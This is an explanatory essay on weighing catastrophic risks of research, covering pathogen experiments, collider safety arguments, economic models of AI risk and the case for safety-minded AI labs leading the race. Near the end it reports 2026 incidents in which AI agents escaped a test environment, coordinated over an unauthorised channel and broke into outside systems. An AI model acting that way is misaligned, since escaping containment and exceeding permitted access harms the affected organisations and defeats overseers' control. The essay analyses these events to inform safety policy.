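Fouchier declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent. His critics had no such stake, but they were campaigning for a halt. A reader who cannot judge the virology might give Fouchier a 90% chance of being right and his critics 10%. Fouchier's figure adds almost nothing to the expected toll, which is therefore about a tenth of the critics' figure, or 200 to 160,000 deaths per laboratory-year. Even someone who thinks he is very probably right should want a substantial benefit in return.

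Fouchier argued that the benefit was substantial, because natural flu pandemics arrive about every 30 years and the experiments could help to predict them. If this work prevented 1% of the deaths in a pandemic that would otherwise kill ten million people, it would save about 3,300 lives a year on average. That would more than outweigh the risk at the low end of the range but fall far short at the high end. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that it would save any lives. Health officials watch for a particular mutation as a warning sign, and the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic did not have it.

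In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Alison Galvani applied the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, an experiment that endangers life must promise a benefit that outweighs the danger and that nobody could get by safer means. An experiment could be expected to save more lives than it takes and still fail this test, if a safer experiment would save nearly as many.

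### When the benefits enter the sum

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, the economist who studied independent discoveries, tried to weigh the benefits and dangers of science as a whole by asking what would happen if all science stopped for a year. People would lose some future income and health, but dangerous biological capabilities would arrive later, so the world would spend less time exposed to engineered pandemics. He based his estimates of the danger on a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists in the tournament put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at about 0.01%.

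Clancy found that the returns to science were strongly positive if he set extinction aside. Once he included it, the answer depended on whose forecast he used and how much he valued the distant future. A simpler, rough calculation shows why. If the specialists' 1% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, each extra year of exposure adds about a million expected deaths among eight billion people. The superforecasters' figure gives about 10,000. If a year of research permanently lowered the world's 60 million annual deaths by one in a thousand, it would save 60,000 lives a year and make up for even a million deaths within 17 years. But if extinction also prevents the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent imagined, medical benefits to the next few generations are tiny by comparison. The answer would then depend on whether faster science raises or lowers the total chance of extinction, and better vaccines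 might lower it.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled the choice for AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People should continue while

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and v the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones sets v at 6 to begin with, roughly what Americans' behaviour towards risk implies. The first year gains 10% and costs 1% × 6, or 6%, so it is worth having. If the yearly risk were 2% the cost would be 12%, and people should never start.

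As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. So at some point they should stop using AI. That point depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

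| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the present level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Many readers will find a one-in-three chance of extinction monstrous and take it as a reason to reject γ = 1 rather than as advice. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, and we cannot infer from ordinary shopping or saving how people would value 55 times their present consumption.

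Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra money does, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death, if he cared only about his expected years of life. That calculation, too, leaves out everyone not yet born. The models also take the yearly risk as given, whereas Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it depends partly on who builds the technology.

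### What if the estimate itself is wrong?

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually much greater than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this exact. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

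The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals examined their papers as closely as the leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

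Good physicists make such mistakes about dangerous experiments. In 1954 the Los Alamos laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which it expected to yield four to eight megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

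Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and Ord's group thought nobody had good grounds for claiming that it was. Michelangelo Mangano, who had helped write the main safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small is almost useless as a guide to the real risk, because the chance that he had made an error was so much larger.

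But their demand was too strict for colliders. If an argument for safety fails, we return to the estimate of risk we had before it, and nobody had a positive reason to think that colliders destroy planets. The correction matters more for pathogens, because viruses have escaped from laboratories before. Independent arguments also help, since the case for safety fails only if all of them do. The main black-hole study had three: black holes would evaporate; any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would have been dangerous too; and the survival of dense stars ruled out stable ones that could consume the Earth quickly.

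Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. A related worry, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, is that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster could outweigh any ordinary consideration. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. Those probabilities are matters of judgement, but a government that has to permit or forbid something cannot wait for better estimates.

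### Can anyone accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Expected-value reasoning adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them or whether those people agreed. The Nuremberg Code first requires the consent of the person at risk, but a flu experiment that could start a pandemic puts nearly everyone at risk without asking them. Requiring unanimous consent would be unworkable. Airlines also put people on the ground at some risk without asking them, and most of us think this is fair because the risk is very small, we also benefit from flying, and the law compensates victims. But extinction would leave no one to compensate, and future people cannot consent to the risk, although they would inherit the benefits if all went well.

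The best reply to the objection from consent is that patients who die waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay either, so caution also harms people who had no say. This does not show that the two harms are equally bad, since most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The reply also applies only to research that would plausibly lead to a cure.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole, however good the odds or the prize. He thought individuals may gamble with their own lives, but humanity has a duty to go on existing. He allowed an exception for desperate gambles to prevent a supreme evil, but none for the sake of progress. When the consequences were uncertain, he wanted people to give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones.

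Jonas's rule fits the common feeling that extinction is more than a very large number of deaths. It would forbid the 40 years of AI in Jones's first row whatever the value of γ. But a ban on every gamble with human survival gives no guidance when all the options carry some risk of extinction. Refusing to study dangerous pathogens, for example, might leave people defenceless against a natural or deliberate plague. The most workable version of the rule is probably to choose whatever makes extinction least likely, and weigh benefits only among options that are about equally safe. This version still requires the kind of estimates Jonas distrusted. It would rule out mirror bacteria, but it is much less clear that it would rule out a collider.

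### How free should inquiry be?

Scientists often answer such proposals by appealing to freedom of inquiry, which there are good practical reasons to protect. Nobody can reliably predict which research will be useful, and a government with the power to forbid questions may use it to protect itself. Safety also depends on free criticism. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found the weaknesses in the Brookhaven arguments because they were free to look for them.

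These reasons support the freedom to ask questions, publish and disagree much more strongly than the freedom to experiment. A doctor's curiosity about a disease does not entitle him to infect people with it. Publication is harder to classify, since a recipe for a pathogen is both speech and a means of doing harm.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued that people do not have an unlimited right to inquire. John Stuart Mill had defended free discussion because it helps people work out for themselves how to live. Kitcher argued that Mill's reasoning therefore counts against research that would probably make this harder for people who are already disadvantaged. His main example was research on supposed differences in ability between races. He did not want governments to ban it, because a ban would make the claims look like suppressed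 truths. His argument extends easily to physical dangers, since research that kills people also ends their chance to work out how to live. But his objection to a ban does not apply to a secret pathogen laboratory, which would gain nothing from appearing to be suppressed.

Kitcher also rejected the idea that every truth is valuable. Nobody needs endless truths such as the number of grains of sand on a particular beach. People's practical needs and curiosity make some truths significant. So a scientist has to explain why the particular knowledge he seeks matters enough to justify the risk, not just say that knowledge is good.

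Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists have the same duties as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly exposes others to an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk that they should have. Being a scientist would cancel these duties only if knowledge were worth more than everything else, which she thought plainly false. Scientists could hand the duties to someone else, but that person would have to watch their work closely and be able to overrule them. Scientists who want to keep their freedom must therefore think about the consequences themselves.

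By this standard, the physicists of 1942 did well to check whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they built one. The scientists trying to make mirror cells were not reckless, since they stopped when they understood the danger. They had not heeded an old published warning, but hardly anyone else had, so they were probably no more negligent than others in their field.

### What is curiosity worth against other people's lives?

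Governments have spent billions on colliders with no practical use in mind, although the same money could have saved many lives through vaccines or mosquito nets. Most people do not think this is wicked, so they accept that knowledge for its own sake can sometimes justify passing up a chance to save lives. Kent's example suggests that it is much harder to justify research that would itself take lives. If Brookhaven had announced that its experiment would certainly kill 120 strangers, nobody would have defended it on the grounds that the physics was interesting.

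Many people enjoy knowing what the universe consists of, and this public benefit counts in favor of the research. A scientist's pleasure in being the one to find out is also a real good, but only one person gets it, and he would have to weigh it against a risk to everybody else. He is entitled to risk his own safety for it. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could cause stomach disease, and he made only himself ill.

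So the sweetness of a discovery can be a scientist's reason for choosing between two harmless problems. It can also keep them working on a useful but unpopular one, as it did with Hinton. But it doesn't justify endangering others once the expected harm is at all serious, because the people exposed to the danger would have no reason to accept that justification. Of the reasons Hinton mentioned to Bostrom, only the "usual arguments" he dismissed could have justified his work.

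## Why might it be better for careful people to lead?

Some of the people who think AI could kill everyone have founded companies to build it, on the grounds that somebody less careful would otherwise be in front. Their careful-leader argument has five premises:

1. The technology is coming whether or not careful people work on it.
2. The choices of whoever leads its development change how dangerous it is.
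3. Careful people would make better choices than the people who would otherwise lead.
4. They can stay careful while leading, despite the money and the competition.
5. Their entry does not speed up the race, or make their rivals more reckless, by enough to cancel the gain.

Most of these are matters of degree. Careful people might lead only slightly better, or speed up the race only slightly, and then the conclusion depends on which effect is larger.

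### Who has reasoned this way?

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, said on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that he ranked AI first among the risks of the century. When the founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they gained far more money and computing power than a start-up could raise. They tried to keep some control through a ban on military use and the ethics board that Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Bostrom later told The Guardian that he knew of no other small group that had joined a large company and set up a way to oversee how it used their inventions. DeepMind would not give the newspaper any details of the board.

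The next people to make the argument were worried about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in an email that Internal Tech Emails reproduces in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. That November, a month before OpenAI launched, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI has since published.

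In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Demis Hassabis, who ran it, could create a dictatorship. So Musk did not regard DeepMind's founders as the careful people, even though they had asked for an ethics board.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it needed to build advanced models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, because safety research at the frontier could speed up dangerous technology. It generally did not publish work that made models more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude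 in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when publicly available models had come closer to it in capability.

This is mainly an argument for staying near the front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls his strategy the *race to the top*, meaning competition that pushes AI companies to adopt each other's safety practices. For example, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei also asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

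Amodei thinks a company has more influence when it is ahead, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He insists that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, an idea close to what Altman proposed in 2015.

### When would a careful entrant lower the risk?

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose one company is certain to build a powerful AI, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then enters the race. It wins half the time, and when it wins, the risk is only 15%. But the incumbent now has a rival and cuts corners, so when it wins, the risk is 25%. The total risk is

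0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%

so the careful company has achieved nothing. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The entrant wins 60% of the time | 19% |
| The entrant wins 25% of the time | 22.5% |
| The entrant's own risk is 10% | 17.5% |
| The entrant's own risk rises to 20% under pressure | 22.5% |
| Competition raises the incumbent's risk only to 22% | 18.5% |
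| Competition raises the incumbent's risk to 30% | 22.5% |
| The incumbent copies the entrant's methods, and its risk falls to 18% | 16.5% |

In general, if p is the entrant's chance of winning, entry lowers the total risk when

p × (incumbent's original risk − entrant's risk) > (1 − p) × (rise in incumbent's risk)

An entrant that will probably lose therefore has to be much safer. If it wins only a quarter of the time, it must get its own risk below 5% to reduce the total risk. The argument is much stronger against a very dangerous incumbent. If the incumbent's risk were 40% and rose to 45%, the same entrant would reduce the total to 30%. This gives founders a motive to think badly of whoever is ahead.

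The example assumes that only the winner's AI matters. If both companies finish, and either can cause the catastrophe independently, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.75, or 36%, compared with 20% for the incumbent alone. Amodei's reply is that well-made AI is likely to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. But the careful company's AI would have to cut the incumbent's risk from 25% to about 6% just to bring the total back to 20%.

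### Why would competition make companies less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

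A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, because who wins matters only if the AI works. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

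s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if that comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with µ, because when capability varies a lot, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader can afford precautions only in proportion to its lead, since the runner-up will cut its own safety if that gives it a worthwhile chance. With µ at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

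| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams can help, however, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

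All the teams in this model want the same things, and only competition makes them reckless. A team that refused to cut its safety would lose more often. With two teams and µ at 2, a team that kept s at 1 while its rival dropped to 0.5 would win 28% of the time. So careful people have to be more capable than their rivals to win as often. They also shouldn't hate their rivals, because the model's teams take the fewest precautions when e is close to 1, which is where Musk's view of DeepMind would put it.

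### What do newer models add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show how another competitor affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A lab that speeds up gets a better chance of the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan assumes, based on a published scenario, that three racing labs carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model then gives a 53% chance with two labs and 81% with four or five.

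The labs in Gan's model all devote 5% of their computing power to safety, so none of them is a careful entrant. Gan also calculates that if all three devoted 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, even though the labs would undo part of the benefit by racing faster. A third lab that persuaded both its rivals to join it in this fivefold increase would therefore leave the world about as safe as it was with two labs. The figures describe a scenario, not the real companies, but they suggest how much a race to the top may have to achieve just to offset the risk added by the extra competitor. Restraint by one lab alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone, because the others slow down only partly.

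A careful company that pulls ahead may also frighten its rivals into taking more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than a company, but this is some evidence against Amodei's view that it is better to exert influence by leading.

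The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms care only about profit, and safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could happen that would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm with a reputation for restraint might be most useful in this middle range, because its rival could slow down without expecting to lose the lead.

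Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues had found that ignorance made the race safer. The results differ mostly because Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond. Real companies release models every few months and study each other's closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer analysis is the better guide on this point, and a careful company probably does some good by being open about what it has built.

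### Does the race to the top require leading?

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in a reply to Amodei's essay that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so the improvement doesn't justify the extra speed. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can run a race to the top without being in first place.

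This concession weakens the argument more than Amodei allows. In the invented example, if the incumbent copied the entrant's methods and its risk fell to 18%, the total risk would be 17.7% even if the entrant won only one time in ten. A company that reduces risk mainly by setting an example barely needs to win, so the case for leading depends on how much more influence the front-runner has, and Amodei has only his impression of that. He can fairly reply that nobody copies a company that has fallen far behind, and that the best researchers want to work on the best models. But this supports being close to the front, which is roughly where Anthropic said it was in 2023.

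The evidence that rivals do copy safety practices is also weak. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak complained that the statement did not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's story about recruits is a plausible answer, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of people. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters. A company can also become "interested" in a safety practice without adopting it.

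### Was the technology coming anyway?

When DeepMind started in 2010, hardly any serious company was trying to build general AI, so its founders had the least reason to think someone else would soon do it if they didn't. Altman had more reason to think so in 2015, largely because DeepMind existed. By 2021, Anthropic's founders could point to both DeepMind and OpenAI. The first premise became more convincing each time, partly because people had already acted on it.

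*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Belief in the premise can also stop fear from slowing anyone down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would strike every player equally, whoever caused it, so a larger catastrophe does not make anyone more willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave differently because a firm can lower the danger by pausing. A company that is sure its rivals will carry on regardless has no such reason to pause.

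Amodei still thinks a halt is both infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection is not that strong, because America is far enough ahead of China and has enough other ways to hold it back. He asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone. This is a good question because the careful-leader argument gives a company no reason to oppose an agreement that all companies stop.

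### Would careful people make it safer?

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back. This is clearly true of present systems, and Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of their problems. But he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for a superintelligence, and he finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes they will.

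In 2023, Anthropic described a range of scenarios, from one in which existing methods are nearly enough to make very advanced AI safe to one in which nobody can make it safe. It hardly matters who leads if safety is easy. If safety is impossible, a careful leader's AI is about as deadly as anyone else's, and the only useful thing the leader can do with its position is stop and raise the alarm. The argument for a careful leader is strongest between these extremes, where safety is difficult but achievable with skill and effort.

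Nobody knows which scenario we are in. Anthropic warned that the worst might look like the best until very powerful systems existed, and said it should assume it might be in a bad scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect it to find out in time. Much of Anthropic's research is meant to ensure that it would, by developing ways to detect deception and other dangerous behaviour, but the promise is only as reliable as those methods.

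Another problem is that the careful people who lead choose themselves. Among people who worry about AI, those who think it very likely to kill everyone mostly refuse to build it, while those who think the danger is manageable are more willing to start companies. The founders will therefore tend to be more optimistic than worried people as a group, and too optimistic if the pessimists are right. This is much like the unilateralist's curse, in which the party that acts is often the one that has most underestimated the risk.

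A defender can say that careful people should be compared with whoever would otherwise lead, not with the most worried person alive. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster will probably take more care than someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy. That seems right, but not all of a new company's caution is new to the field. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a company that hires cautious people away from its rivals leaves those rivals with fewer of them. Greater risk at the rivals then offsets some of the safety gained at the new company.

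### Can they stay careful?

Matuschak also complained that Anthropic's statement did not discuss incentives. He wrote that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. This pressure grows with the company's success, and the appeal of discovery adds to it.

The founders evidently saw the problem, since all of them attached some restraint to their plans. These restraints protect the public only if the people they restrict cannot remove them. DeepMind had an ethics board and a ban on military use, though Google has since agreed to let the American military use its models, as *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts. Altman wanted a board that could refuse to release a dangerous technology. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make a commitment, which outsiders could check,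 to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

Anthropic's defenders can point to its decision to hold Claude back in 2022, when it could have released it. That was a sacrifice, but a small company with few customers and modest investments gives up less by waiting than a leader does. Amodei says Anthropic has since given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, many times. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

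## What has happened at the companies founded on that argument?

If the careful-leader argument is right, the companies founded on it should have made real sacrifices for safety without making the race much faster, and their rivals should have copied their practices. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it matters which parts outsiders can confirm.

### What has caution cost Anthropic?

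Outsiders can confirm part of Anthropic's story about holding Claude back in 2022. Its researchers published a paper that April about a conversational assistant they had trained, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. It gave up the chance to be first with what became one of the fastest-growing products in history. But even OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, so Anthropic probably lost far more than it had expected to, and the loss overstates how much it was willing to sacrifice.

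The larger sacrifice came in 2026. In an X post that October, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, then its most capable, in February but did not make them generally available until June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The restricted access was public at the time, which confirms the delay, but how much of its lead Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Demand for Claude had already outgrown the computing power Anthropic had planned for, so it might not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone in February anyway. The delay did give companies time to repair their software. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting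 software flaws.

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. He also cited its clash with the Pentagon in February 2026, which he said could have seriously damaged the company. Refusing the Pentagon's demands also had some commercial benefit. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios.

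Calvin had his own list, which included a team to design custom chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. They are ordinary for a company at the frontier, but that will not reassure a critic who thinks the frontier is moving too fast. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfigured test. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were substantial, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

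Anthropic has therefore given up some revenue and time, as Amodei claims. Nobody outside the company can say how much, because that depends on what it would have earned otherwise.

### How did OpenAI become a commercial company?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its mission, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails and private notes public.

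By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money to compete with Google. Musk agreed but wanted to be majority owner and chief executive. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that this structure could let him become a dictator, the outcome they had founded OpenAI to prevent. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he warned the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

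In March 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In October 2025 OpenAI removed that limit and turned the arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

Brockman's 2017 notes are the most awkward document for OpenAI. He wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and it became a company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says that the notes concern the negotiations over Musk's demands and that his lawyers took them out of context. The emails are awkward for Musk too, since he had favoured a commercial company as long as he controlled it.

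Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, the documents show why the fourth premise, that careful people can stay careful while leading, is hard to satisfy. The founders' own goal of beating Google required billions of dollars, and investors who supply that much usually expect a return. Safety commitments also weakened. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work on controlling superintelligence, and it dissolved the team ten months later.

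### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards. Anthropic would test its models as they improved and pause if one reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

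OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and Meta and Musk's company xAI produced theirs in 2025. This is the best evidence for a race to the top. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also helped to develop the idea and urged every company to adopt it, and the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies before its own summit in November 2023. Some companies would probably have written a framework even without Anthropic.

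The frameworks affected model releases as well as public relations. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with extra biological safeguards because they saw early signs that it was approaching a threshold or could not rule that out. The companies may have been responding to similar results rather than to one another.

The companies also wrote similar exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. This is the replaceability excuse applied to a company. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements in much the same circumstances.

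In February 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now consider pausing only if it had a significant lead. In a passage of the new policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That could well be true. But a company that is far ahead loses little by stopping, so a promise to stop matters most when a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for that situation.

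Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Max Tegmark, the physicist who noticed the gap in the collider argument and now campaigns on AI, blames the companies for the race they cite as their reason. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic supported a Californian safety law, SB 53, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. But Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic then wrote contains no binding rules about how it uses models internally.

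### What went wrong in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

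Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had entered outside systems without permission during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside contractor's test environment had been misconfigured. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

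Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He described Anthropic's incidents as less severe than OpenAI's but said every company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

The incidents count against the idea that safety-minded founders will reliably keep their models under control. They do not show that these companies are more dangerous than others, because a company that tests its models harder and searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents. Nobody has comparable figures for companies that check less carefully.

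### How much did the companies slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by stopping some of their work. The table lists what they held back after July.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason given | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some frontier training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The July break-in | METR examined the break-in, not the pause |
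| August | Anthropic: some higher-risk training for several weeks, and new product features | Its own models' unauthorised actions | None |
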